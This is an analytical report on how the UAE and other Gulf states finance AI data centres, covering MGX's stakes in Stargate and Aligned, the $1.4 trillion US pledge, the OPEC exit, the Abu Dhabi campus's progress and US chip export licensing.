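In January 2025 OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and MGX announced Stargate, a company that planned to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States. It would invest $100 billion at the start and the rest over four years, partly with borrowed money, according to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI named MGX as one of the first shareholders, but that OpenAI and SoftBank were the lead partners and SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, would chair the company.

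OpenAI and SoftBank were each to invest $19 billion, and Oracle and MGX $7 billion between them, according to Data Center Dynamics, which cited The Information. MGX would therefore have supplied less than 7% of the first $100 billion. The four companies' investments totaled $45 billion, and they expected to borrow much of the rest. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank then disagreed over who would control the planned sites, which delayed the project, Tom's Hardware reported.

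MGX has also financed Stargate through Vantage, an American company that builds and runs data centres. The Information reported that MGX bought a minority stake in Vantage in 2024. MGX's later investments in Vantage support 2.3 gigawatts of Stargate sites in Texas and Wisconsin, according to Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's year-end board meeting for 2025* (2025).

The largest completed purchase is Aligned Data Centers. On 21 July 2026, MGX and its partners finished buying all of the company's shares from funds run by the Australian group Macquarie (Aligned Data Centers, 2026). Macquarie (2026) put Aligned's size at 51 campuses and more than 6.4 gigawatts, including planned capacity. A person familiar with the sale told The Information that MGX was to become the biggest shareholder. The buyers have since committed another $5 billion to expand the business.

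MGX paid much less for Aligned than the $40 billion price often given in press reports. That figure is Aligned's enterprise value, which includes the company's debts as well as its shares, and MGX split the cost of the shares with several partners. One was Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), which is owned by the American asset manager BlackRock. An arm of Kuwait's sovereign fund also took part in the deal, according to its law firm, Milbank (2026). If, say, $15 billion of the total were debt and MGX took 40% of the shares, it would have paid $10 billion.

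The other main partner was the AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), which MGX set up in 2024 with BlackRock, GIP and Microsoft. Nvidia joined later. According to The National (2025), the partnership aims to invest $30 billion of its partners' money and borrow enough to buy up to $100 billion of assets. MGX's chief executive, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, is the partnership's vice chairman, so MGX has some influence over what it buys even where other investors supply most of the money.

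Borrowing on this scale increases both profits and losses. Suppose the partnership owned $100 billion of data centres, of which $70 billion was debt at 6% interest. If the data centres earned 8%, the owners would keep $3.8 billion after interest, a return of almost 13% on their $30 billion. If they earned 5%, the owners would keep $0.8 billion, a return of less than 3%. If the data centres lost 15% of their value, the owners would lose half of their investment. Chips lose value much faster than buildings and power connections do, so the risk depends heavily on whether the landlord or the tenant owns the chips.

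Some of the money stays in the UAE, where MGX owns part of Khazna and through it supports the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus. American companies also invest there. Microsoft and G42 announced a 200-megawatt expansion of Khazna's capacity as part of a wider $15 billion commitment, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In May 2026 MGX expected its portfolio companies to have more than eight gigawatts under contract by the end of the year. That total includes unbuilt capacity and the full capacity of companies that MGX only partly owns.

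### Whose $49 billion?

On 1 July 2026 MGX announced that it had raised $49 billion for its first fund, $4 billion more than its target. Its investors came from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, and the fund had already bought into 14 companies, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026). The $49 billion consists of commitments, which investors in this kind of fund usually pay in parts when the manager finds something to buy.

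According to Tolomia (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's MGX, backer of Anthropic and OpenAI*, most Gulf sovereign funds mainly invest their own state's money, but Abu Dhabi designed MGX to attract outside investors as well. Their money lets MGX make bigger purchases than the state would want to fund alone. If MGX charges fees, as most fund managers do, it also earns money from managing their capital. A yearly fee of 1% on $49 billion, for example, would bring in $490 million even if the investments gained nothing.

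MGX's announcement did not separate outside investors' money from Abu Dhabi's. If Mubadala had committed $20 billion, outsiders would have supplied the other $29 billion. Some of those outsiders could be other Emirati state funds, since the Gulf is one of the four regions listed. The total therefore shows that MGX can raise a lot of money, but not how much came from foreign investors who were free to decline.

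The same uncertainty affects the profits, because if MGX bought some of its Anthropic shares through the fund, part of the $20 billion gain belongs to the fund's other investors. Abu Dhabi would keep its own share and any fees MGX charged for managing the other investors' money.

MGX wants to manage more than $100 billion in the long run and to invest up to $10 billion a year, Tolomia reported, citing Bloomberg. At $10 billion a year, the $49 billion would last about five years.

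### Oil companies as AI investors

Some oil money reaches AI without going through the treasury. Saudi Aramco acquired "a significant minority stake" in Humain, Saudi Arabia's state AI company, according to Bloomberg's *Middle East's AI Champions Are Drawing Firepower From Oil Giants* (2025). Humain, which was founded by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund (PIF), has invested in xAI, so Aramco has an indirect interest in an American AI developer.

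ADNOC is both an investor in AI and a customer, since it part-owns AIQ and pays it for software. Its investment company, XRG, is linked to AI through energy, as in the 2025 agreement to help supply Microsoft's data centres. XRG's main businesses are gas, chemicals and low-carbon power, and it can profit from growing demand for electricity whichever AI developer succeeds. A gas investor would lose less than a shareholder in OpenAI if one model failed, because factories and homes also buy gas.

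When an oil company invests directly, the government gives up some control over its budget. If Aramco puts money into Humain, it can't pay that money to the Saudi treasury as a dividend. Oil companies also need money for new wells and repairs, and a fall in the oil price could leave them short of cash just when their AI investments require more.

### The $1.4 trillion pledge

In March 2025, after Sheikh Tahnoon visited Washington, the White House announced that the UAE would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls this an "investment framework" with AI at its centre. The pledge also covers semiconductors, energy and manufacturing. It helps the UAE diplomatically too, because Washington has linked chip exports to Emirati investment in America.

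The embassy does not break the total down by year, fund or industry, or say what the UAE would have invested anyway. Some of the best-known investments came before the pledge. MGX helped launch the AI Infrastructure Partnership in 2024 and Stargate in January 2025, and Mubadala has backed the chipmaker GlobalFoundries for more than 15 years. Further spending on these projects could reasonably count towards the pledge, but then only part of the pledge would be new investment.

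In May 2025 Al Jaber said that the enterprise value of Emirati investments in American energy would rise from $70 billion to $440 billion by 2035. That $370 billion increase would be about a quarter of the whole pledge. Enterprise value includes debt and often the shares of other owners, so the UAE could reach $440 billion with far less than $370 billion of its own money.

So far, only a small part of the pledge can be traced to AI purchases. A very generous count, including the whole $40 billion value of Aligned, the $5 billion for its expansion and all of MGX's $49 billion fund, comes to $94 billion, less than 7% of the pledge. That figure includes debts, partners' money and commitments that MGX hasn't yet spent. The total for all industries must be higher than MGX's part, because Abu Dhabi's other funds also buy American shares, property and companies, but they rarely announce which purchases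 count towards the pledge.

Spread evenly, the pledge comes to $140 billion a year. The table compares this with the size of the economy and with the public finances in 2024. For the size of the economy, it uses twice the official estimate of output for the first half of 2026.

| Measure | Amount (billion dollars) | $140 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| UAE economy, yearly rate in 2026 | 524 | 27% |
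| All public revenue, 2024 | 154 | 91% |
| Oil and gas exports, 2024 | 122 | 114% |
| Budget surplus, 2024 | 35 | 395% |

The UAE could not pay for the pledge out of its yearly surplus, but it could move wealth it already has. If a fund sold $10 billion of European bonds and bought American data centres with the proceeds, its investment in the United States would rise by $10 billion without any new saving by the UAE. The pledge is therefore possible, but much of the money would probably come from selling existing assets and from borrowing.

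The other Gulf pledges raise the same problem. Saudi Arabia promised in May 2025 to invest $600 billion in the United States over four years, and in November it raised the figure to almost $1 trillion. The original pledge came to $150 billion a year, roughly an eighth of the Saudi economy, and the kingdom was already running a budget deficit. Qatar's sovereign fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, planned to invest $500 billion over ten years. That is $50 billion a year, or between a fifth and a quarter of Qatar's output, a share close to the UAE's. The Qatari fund owns shares in Anthropic and xAI, so some of its money has also reached AI developers, but neither country's pledge is limited to AI.

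### Leaving OPEC to sell more oil

The UAE announced on 28 April 2026 that it would leave OPEC, and it left on 1 May. Suhail Al Mazrouei, the energy minister, cited the country's long-term economic plans and its wish for more flexibility, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *UAE To Exit OPEC After 60 Years, Citing New Market Reality* (2026). Before the war the UAE could produce 4.8 million barrels a day but had an OPEC quota of 3.2 million, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026), so a third of its capacity went unused.

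Indranil Ghosh linked the UAE's exit from OPEC to AI in *The UAE's OPEC exit frees up oil wealth as it bets big on AI*, published in Rest of World in May. According to PulseAugur's summary, *UAE exits OPEC to fund AI infrastructure boom with oil wealth*, Ghosh argues that the UAE can pump more oil and put the extra billions into data centres at home and energy abroad. ORF America's *How the UAE's Exit from OPEC Exposes the New Realities* makes the same link, describing Abu Dhabi as extracting all it can now and "cycling the proceeds into compute".

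The extra revenue is put at $61 billion. If that means one year's sales, the UAE would have to sell its idle capacity of 1.6 million barrels a day (584 million a year) at about $104 a barrel, well above the IMF's projected 2026 price of $66.30. At the IMF's price, the same oil would bring in $38.7 billion. To earn $61 billion at that price, the UAE would have to sell an extra 2.5 million barrels a day, for a total of 5.7 million, which is more than the capacity of five million that ADNOC aims to reach by 2027. Fortune (2026) reported an earlier estimate by researchers at the Baker Institute, an American policy centre, that unlimited production would bring in an extra $50 billion a year or more. Earning $50 billion from 1.6 million barrels a day would require a price of about $86.

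Even $38.7 billion overstates the gain if the extra oil lowers the price. If the price fell by $5 a barrel, the UAE would lose $5 on every barrel it sold, including those it was already selling, and the gain would shrink to about $30 billion. Extraction costs and the shares of ADNOC's foreign partners reduce it further. Mills (2026), in *A world without Opec*, expects oil to be cheaper on average and much more volatile if OPEC stops working. That would make it harder for the UAE government to keep investment promises that run for ten years.

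High prices and high volumes are also hard to get at the same time. The war with Iran raised prices partly by keeping Gulf oil, including some of the UAE's, from reaching buyers. By July Gulf exports were recovering, prices were falling and traders feared a glut, according to Fortune (2026). Zawya's *UAE's post‑OPEC expansion push to lift oil output above 5mln bpd* reports that the International Energy Agency still expected the UAE to produce more than five million barrels a day in 2027. The extra volume is therefore credible, but a price above $100 a barrel is a poor basis for a long-term plan.

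The exit can make sense even at a lower price. The economist Steve Hanke told Fortune (2026) that the war had sharply raised the UAE's discount rate, because Iran might block or damage its exports again. A barrel that will sell for $70 in ten years is worth about $27 today at a discount rate of 10%, but only $17 at 15%. Hanke concluded that the UAE now has "a big incentive" to produce sooner. A higher discount rate is a reason to turn oil into other assets quickly, whether or not they involve AI.

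MGX had also been buying AI companies for two years before the UAE left OPEC, so it didn't depend on the extra oil. The IMF had already forecast higher output by then, so the exit does not account for all of the increase.

### Whether the money is enough

The main argument against the pledges is that the UAE may lack the cash to meet them. Adding all $38.7 billion of extra oil sales to the 2024 surplus gives about $74 billion, just over half of what the American pledge requires each year. The same money also has to pay for the Abu Dhabi campus, repairs after the war and ordinary public spending. Much of the funds' wealth is in property, private companies and infrastructure, which can take months or years to sell at a good price. In the spring of 2026 the UAE asked the US Treasury for a currency swap, which would let it borrow dollars against dirhams. The request may have been a sign that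 the UAE was short of dollars, but Huxiu read it as pressure on Washington, with an implied threat to sell oil in other currencies.

Defenders of the funds reply that the yearly surplus is the wrong measure. Semafor's *UAE exits OPEC to chase the future economy* argues that Abu Dhabi has trillions in sovereign wealth and can reinvest it without waiting for high oil prices. A $2 trillion fund earning 5% a year would have $100 billion a year to reinvest, although spending all of that on the pledge would leave none of it for other countries or the budget. The funds are also raising money from outside investors. Mubadala let them into a $25 billion loan portfolio in 2026, Fortune reported, and MGX has its $49 billion fund.

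Borrowing and partners could greatly reduce how much the UAE has to spend. If it counted the full value of everything its funds helped to buy, it could reach $140 billion a year with $42 billion of shareholders' money and $98 billion of debt, the proportions the AI Infrastructure Partnership plans to use. If Emirati funds supplied a third of the shareholders' money, they would need only $14 billion a year, well within the 2024 surplus, but they would be entitled to only a third of the profits left after interest.

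## The five-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus and other large Gulf data centres

On 8 December 2026 Khazna announced that it had finished the first two buildings on the Abu Dhabi campus (Nagraj 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*). They will hold 200 megawatts of the planned five gigawatts. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that Khazna was only starting to commission the buildings, which means testing them before customers move in.

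### Who owns, runs and rents it

The campus has an Emirati landlord and mostly American tenants. When the UAE and US governments announced it in May 2025, they put G42 in charge of a group of American partners that would build and invest in it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 pays for the buildings, and Khazna constructs them. MGX and the American investment firm Silver Lake bought minority stakes in Khazna in April 2025, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Khazna breaks ground on two data centers in Abu Dhabi*.

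G42 said OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data centre, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). This fits the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1*, in which Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, promised that American companies would operate the campus's data centres and sell cloud services from them across the region.

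Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centres, estimates in *OpenAI Stargate UAE* that G42 probably owns the chips. If so, G42 carries most of the financial risk, because the chips cost more than the buildings that house them and a tenant renting them can leave when its contract ends.

It is less clear who owns the land. Abu Dhabi's government controls most undeveloped land in the emirate, so Khazna probably holds the site on a grant or long lease from the state. State-controlled companies also run the electricity grid. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

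Sources differ on who will use the campus's computing capacity. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the user, while UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE On Track for 2026 Launch* (2025) describes the capacity as meant for American companies in general. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the first gigawatt could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

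The choice of customer affects how much the UAE can earn from exporting AI. Suppose OpenAI used chips in Abu Dhabi to serve a bank in India. The bank would pay OpenAI, OpenAI would pay rent to G42, and only the rent would be an Emirati export. If the customer were an Emirati ministry, the UAE would be paying OpenAI for a service that runs on G42's chips, and could pay more than it received in rent.

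### Five gigawatts, one gigawatt, 200 megawatts

Stargate UAE, a cluster the partners announced in May 2025, accounts for one of the five gigawatts. The two finished buildings make up its first 200 megawatts. News about the project is easy to misread because "first phase" can mean either the full gigawatt or the 200 megawatts. Reuters used it for the gigawatt, while a photo caption in Nagraj's article describes the first phase as complete, though 800 megawatts of the cluster are unfinished.

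Khazna's schedule for the first 200 megawatts has moved twice. In May 2025 the target was the end of 2026, according to The Decoder. The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) reported that Khaldoon Al Mubarak, Mubadala's chief executive, told a conference that December that the 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. More than 5,000 people were then working on the site. By June 2026 the target was back to the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

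In September Khazna said it still planned to start the 200 megawatts in the fourth quarter, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Arabic. Khazna therefore missed Al Mubarak's date but could still meet the original one if it finished testing in the last three weeks of December. Three weeks would be fast for testing two 100-megawatt buildings, unless Khazna had already tested much of the equipment during construction.

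The rest of the gigawatt will take longer. Epoch AI's central estimate is January 2028, which now looks too early. Its most optimistic case assumed that eight more 100-megawatt buildings would start together in December 2025 and take 18 months, like the first two. But in December 2026, Khazna was still mobilising for the next phase, which normally means bringing in contractors and equipment. If all eight buildings started in January 2027 and took 18 months, they would be finished in July 2028, and Khazna would then have to test them.

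Four of the campus's five planned gigawatts may be built elsewhere. The Straits Times reported that the Iran war had led officials to revise the plan, and that four people familiar with it expected a network of data centres across the UAE instead of a single site. Two people said the first phase would go ahead at its current location, with some changes to protect it from attack. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under "continuous review". Both accounts can be true, since G42 can keep building the first gigawatt while the government decides where to put the rest.

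### What was working in early December

A finished building is only the first of several things a data centre needs before it can earn money.

**Power.** Engineers need electricity to commission a building, but they don't need all of it on the first day. They usually connect large electric heaters that draw as much power as the future servers, then cut the supply on purpose to see whether the batteries and backup generators take over. They also check that the cooling can cope with the heat, which is a serious test in a place where summer temperatures pass 45°C. The start of commissioning therefore doesn't prove that the site has its full 200-megawatt connection. (The headline on Nagraj's article has the buildings generating 200 megawatts, but they will consume it.)

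*The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the UAE received its first shipment of Nvidia chips for the campus in May 2026. Hancock doesn't give the number of chips, and they may not have been installed on arrival. If they were still uninstalled in December, they had lost seven months, or more than a tenth of a five-year working life.

On 18 November, Epoch AI estimated that the site had no working capacity. It projected that the two buildings would be running by 1 December, but its latest satellite image was a year old. A week later, Khazna announced that the buildings were at the start of testing, so the projection was too early. After commissioning, the operators still have to install and connect any remaining racks and run trial jobs before they can offer the computing to users.

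### The Stargate name and OpenAI's commitment

The campus has stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase, according to Al Eqtisadiah. Consistent with this, Nagraj and Telecompaper both referred to the UAE–US AI Campus in their coverage of Khazna's December announcement. OpenAI has also dropped the name from its newer projects and cut back its plans for other Stargate sites abroad. In April 2026 it paused the British site and said it would go ahead when regulation and energy costs allowed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026).

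The change of name is weak evidence that OpenAI is leaving. Stargate began as a joint company with Oracle and SoftBank, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reported that by April it had become a label for all of OpenAI's data centre plans. OpenAI could drop that label without changing any contract. The cuts in other countries are more worrying, because they show that OpenAI will postpone a foreign site when the costs look too high.

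OpenAI told Reuters in September that it was making "good progress on the infrastructure and adoption priorities" in the UAE. It gave Bloomberg a similar statement and declined to elaborate. OpenAI did not say in either statement how much computing it would rent or for how long, and a promise on either point would have been much stronger evidence.

OpenAI has some reasons to stay. G42 is paying for the buildings, so OpenAI needs to spend less of its own money in Abu Dhabi than on a site it financed itself. The UAE is also a customer. OpenAI promised in *Introducing Stargate UAE* to make the UAE the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", and in November 2026 it signed the agreements with ADNOC, Mubadala and the Abu Dhabi government. But OpenAI could keep all these customers while renting only 200 megawatts. In May 2025 the partners had not finalised anything beyond that amount, according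 to IEEE ComSoc.

### How many chips 200 megawatts can run

The number of chips depends on how much power each one needs and on whether "200 megawatts" includes cooling. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 recent AI chips and draws about 120 kilowatts, or about 1.67 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the rack's other electronics.

Data centre companies measure the extra power used for cooling and other equipment by dividing a site's total power by the power that reaches the computers. Khazna's ratio is about 1.5, compared with a regional average of 1.8, its strategy chief Johan Nilerud said in Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* (2025). A Khazna site therefore needs half a watt of extra power for every watt of computing, or 2.5 kilowatts in total per chip.

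| What the figure covers | Chips at 200 MW | Chips at 1 GW | Total site power at 1 GW of stated capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing only | 120,000 | 600,000 | 1.5 GW |
| Computing and cooling | 80,000 | 400,000 | 1 GW |

Epoch AI and Telecompaper both treat the 200 megawatts as computing capacity, so the higher count is more likely. That count is still an upper limit, because storage and the network between racks also use some of the power.

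OpenAI and Oracle expected to run more than two million chips on more than five gigawatts in the United States, according to Bloomberg figures that Siegler quotes. This also comes to about 2.5 kilowatts a chip, which provides a rough check on the Abu Dhabi figure. The exact match is partly luck, since both totals are rounded and most American sites need less cooling than one in Abu Dhabi.

Epoch AI expects the first 200 megawatts to provide as much computing power as 253,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. If each newer chip is as powerful as two and a half H100s, that is about 100,000 chips, which is between the two estimates in the table.

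Going from 200 megawatts to a gigawatt multiplies the power by five, but Epoch AI expects computing capacity to grow eightfold, to the equivalent of about two million H100s, because it assumes that the later buildings will get better chips. One advantage of a delay for G42 is that each megawatt it fills later will provide more computing. The number of chips could be lower than the table suggests, because newer chips often draw more power each. The UAE needs American permission to import the chips.

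The cost depends on the chips. Epoch AI estimates $7.6 billion for the first 200 megawatts and $37.9 billion for the full gigawatt, or about $38 million a megawatt. The Straits Times gives $30 billion for the gigawatt. Hancock gives $30 billion for the entire five-gigawatt campus. That is far too low if it includes chips, because the campus would cost about $190 billion at Epoch AI's rate. For comparison, eNCA reports that the UAE has promised up to €50 billion ($58 billion) for a one-gigawatt AI data centre in France.

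### Microsoft's programme in the UAE

Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it would invest more than $15.2 billion in the UAE by 2029, eNCA reported. The programme includes the 200-megawatt expansion with Khazna, which matches the capacity of the part of the campus that Khazna has just finished. At $38 million a megawatt, the full $15.2 billion would pay for only about 400 megawatts of data centres and chips, twice the size of that expansion.

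Microsoft's plan is smaller than the campus but less speculative. The company has run cloud data centres in the UAE since 2019, so it can add capacity for customers it already serves. These include the Abu Dhabi government, which in 2025 signed a multi-year, $3.54 billion agreement with Microsoft and G42's cloud subsidiary Core42 to build a cloud system for public services, according to Arab News. If demand grew slowly, Microsoft could delay its next 50 megawatts, while a gigawatt cluster designed for one main tenant is harder to scale down.

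### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Saudi Arabia's Humain has a larger target than G42. In May 2025 its plan was 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, according to The Decoder. By September 2026 it was planning more than six gigawatts and said it was on schedule despite the war, Al Eqtisadiah reported. It was also preparing to raise a first $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for data centres. At Epoch AI's cost for Abu Dhabi, six gigawatts would cost about $228 billion, including chips. The $2.5 billion would pay for about 66 megawatts, or about 220 megawatts if Humain borrowed 70% of the total cost.

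The Saudi projects with named customers add up to much less than the six-gigawatt target. Together AI, a San Francisco cloud company, agreed with Humain to build a 250-megawatt data centre, according to *Saudi fires up Gulf AI race with $15bn tech deals at LEAP* (Hancock, 2026). Amazon's cloud business aims to provide up to 50 megawatts with Humain by 2028. xAI plans a Saudi data centre that would start at 50 megawatts and grow to 500. At full size, the three projects would total 800 megawatts, less than a seventh of the target. If xAI doesn't expand its data centre, they would total 350.

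The Together AI project should bring in more than $5 billion in gross annualised revenue in its first year, or $20 million a megawatt. At that rate, the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would earn $4 billion a year and the whole gigawatt would earn $20 billion, about a sixth of what the UAE earned from oil and gas exports in 2024.

This figure is optimistic for G42. It is a forecast, and it covers a company that sells computing to many users, whereas G42 would be renting to a big tenant that can bargain. Much of the income would also leave the country to pay for American chips.

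### Planned and working capacity

Khazna has other sites under construction. Its 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, one of the smaller emirates, was due for delivery in December 2026, more than a year late according to Epoch AI. MEED reported that two more in Abu Dhabi were to add a combined 60 megawatts by the end of the year. Another company, Centix Global AI, has signed a framework agreement for a 200-megawatt campus in Al-Ain, according to MEED's *UAE firm plans 200MW AI data centre campus in Al-Ain* (2026).

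The closest American comparison is OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* reported that the site had two buildings, with six more due in 2026, for a total of 1.2 gigawatts. If all eight buildings are the same size, the first two account for about 300 megawatts.

| Project | Planned | Working | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
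| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 GW | None | Two buildings (200 MW) entering tests, December 2026 |
| Khazna in Ajman | 100 MW | None | Delivery due December 2026 |
| Centix in Al-Ain | 200 MW | None | Framework agreement, December 2026 |
| Humain in Saudi Arabia | More than 6 GW | Unclear | Raising a first $2.5 billion, September 2026 |
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | About 300 MW in early 2026 | Six more buildings due in 2026 |

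The Abu Dhabi campus is planned to be four times the size of Abilene but has fewer buildings, with two of the fifty that five gigawatts would need at 100 megawatts each. OpenAI and Oracle had wanted to expand Abilene to about two gigawatts but reportedly dropped the plan, and TechRadar suggested that OpenAI might prefer sites better suited to newer chips. A tenant in Abu Dhabi could also drop an expansion for that reason.

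Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, told Bloomberg that Gulf funds can pay for buildings and electricity, but that the projects could end up as expensive property with no servers unless Western cloud companies make long commitments. Khazna said in the same report that it had seen no slowdown in demand, but it has an interest in saying so, and signed leases for the next 800 megawatts would be better evidence.

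OpenAI depends far more on the United States than on Abu Dhabi. Bloomberg reported that by April 2026 it had signed US contracts for ten gigawatts, years ahead of its target and ten times the capacity of the Abu Dhabi cluster. Abu Dhabi's investors are similarly weighted towards the United States, since Aligned alone, including its planned sites, has more capacity than the UAE intends to build on its own campus.

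## How Washington controls the supply of AI chips to the UAE

G42 needs US permission to equip its buildings on the Abu Dhabi campus with AI chips, though not to finish the buildings themselves. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design the chips, which are subject to US export law wherever they go. The law covers the first sale abroad, a resale to another country and even a transfer between two companies inside the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides which of these transactions need an export licence.

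BIS rules require a licence to send the most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but BIS enforces this only for certain groups of countries and for companies with headquarters or parents in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Until July 2026 the UAE was in one of those groups, the one BIS uses to control missile technology. BIS then moved the country to a group of close partners, but it still requires a licence for every buyer there that it has not approved, according to the Federal Register notice *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

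### One shipment from order to inspection

A supplier selling Nvidia racks to G42 in the autumn of 2025 would have applied to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence, naming the company that would receive them and everyone who would use them. BIS could then refuse the application, approve it or approve it with conditions.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. G42's allotment would fill less than half of the campus's first 200 megawatts. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the statement did not list. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the department to publish them.

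G42 says it keeps Chinese nationals out of its data centres and monitors how customers use its computing, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). According to Inc. Arabia, the company also says it obtained approval under US guidelines for its compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment.

The campus received its first shipment of chips in May 2026, six months after the approval. Only a first batch had arrived by August, according to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026).

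After delivery, BIS has to check whether the chips stay where they should. It keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works with the local authorities. An inspector can count racks, but needs usage records to learn who is running jobs on them from another country. The agency's chief has also said that enforcement is understaffed, according to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026).

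A bipartisan bill described in the Washington Examiner would make companies verify roughly where exported chips are. A chip could exchange signals with a data centre at a known location. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond would prove that the chip was at most 150 kilometres away. These checks would expose a smuggled chip, but would not detect a Chinese customer remotely using a chip in Abu Dhabi.

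The July 2026 rule removes the export license application for buyers on the approved list. In *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) advise exporters to check that the recipient and all end users are on the list, then carry out the usual checks on sanctions, blacklisted parties and intended use.

### G42's break with Chinese suppliers

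The Biden administration expanded its chip controls in late 2023, which effectively stopped Nvidia from shipping its best chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Both countries had close ties to Chinese technology companies, and US officials feared the chips would end up in China, according to *Trump's AI thaw*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations.

G42 was one of the companies that caused concern. It had built infrastructure with Huawei, and US intelligence officials reportedly found that it had supplied technology that helped China improve its missiles. *American National Security for Sale*, a report by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic minority, cites press accounts of both.

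G42 then chose American suppliers. As part of a deal in April 2024 in which Microsoft invested $1.5 billion, G42 reportedly agreed to pull out of its Chinese investments and remove up to $2 billion of Chinese hardware, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Another Abu Dhabi firm, Lunate, took over G42's China fund, so the holdings stayed in the emirate.

The change still helped G42 get chips. Semafor (2024) reported that by September 2024 the US had approved a sale of advanced Nvidia chips to G42, and the company was starting to install them. The Biden administration was therefore willing to allow sales to G42, but in limited amounts.

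### From yearly caps to a list of approved buyers

In January 2025 the outgoing administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which gave some countries unlimited access to chips, capped access for others, including the UAE, and denied it to the rest. The rule was due to take effect in mid-May, which gave Abu Dhabi a few months to lobby against it, using its $1.4 trillion investment pledge as a bargaining tool. Large technology companies and other governments also opposed the rule. The Trump administration rescinded it on 13 May 2025.

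The US–UAE framework, which followed within days, would reportedly let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, including 100,000 for G42. That November, Washington approved 35,000 chips for G42, about a third of its annual share. The number of chips delivered still depended on licences, not on the 500,000 figure.

On 10 July 2026 BIS removed that step for selected buyers. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) gives both military and commercial reasons for the change, including the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The UAE also reaffirmed a promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure. Freifeld (2026) wrote in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the change would create new revenue for American technology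 companies.

| Recipient in the UAE | Licence needed for advanced AI chips? | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
| G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 | No | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | No expiry date |
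| MGX | Yes | BIS "intends to favorably review" applications |
| Other companies, including ADNOC | Yes | May apply to join the list |

The exemption applies only if the company receiving the chips and every end user are approved. The exemption does not name Khazna, so a licence-free delivery to the campus would have to go to G42, Core42 or one of the American companies. ADNOC needs a licence to import the chips for its agents, but it can use computing that G42 provides, as it plans to.

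A company that wants to join the list writes to BIS. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The law firm Latham & Watkins said the details of the process "remain thin". Approved buyers must still obey the separate US rules on forbidden uses and users, so G42 could not pass its chips to a blacklisted Chinese company.

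G42's approval expires less than nine months after the rule took effect. To stay approved, G42 and Core42 must become US companies by then or apply again. The notice gives no criteria for becoming a US company. Leber and colleagues write that Emirati officials reportedly promised G42 would "become a U.S. company, mostly owned by U.S. investors". Al Bayan, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in July that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors.

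If G42 sold a majority stake, Abu Dhabi would keep its access to chips but give up control of its main AI company and more than half of the profits. That would be a major loss for the UAE, which wants AI to replace oil as its main source of income.

### Smuggling, remote access and stolen models

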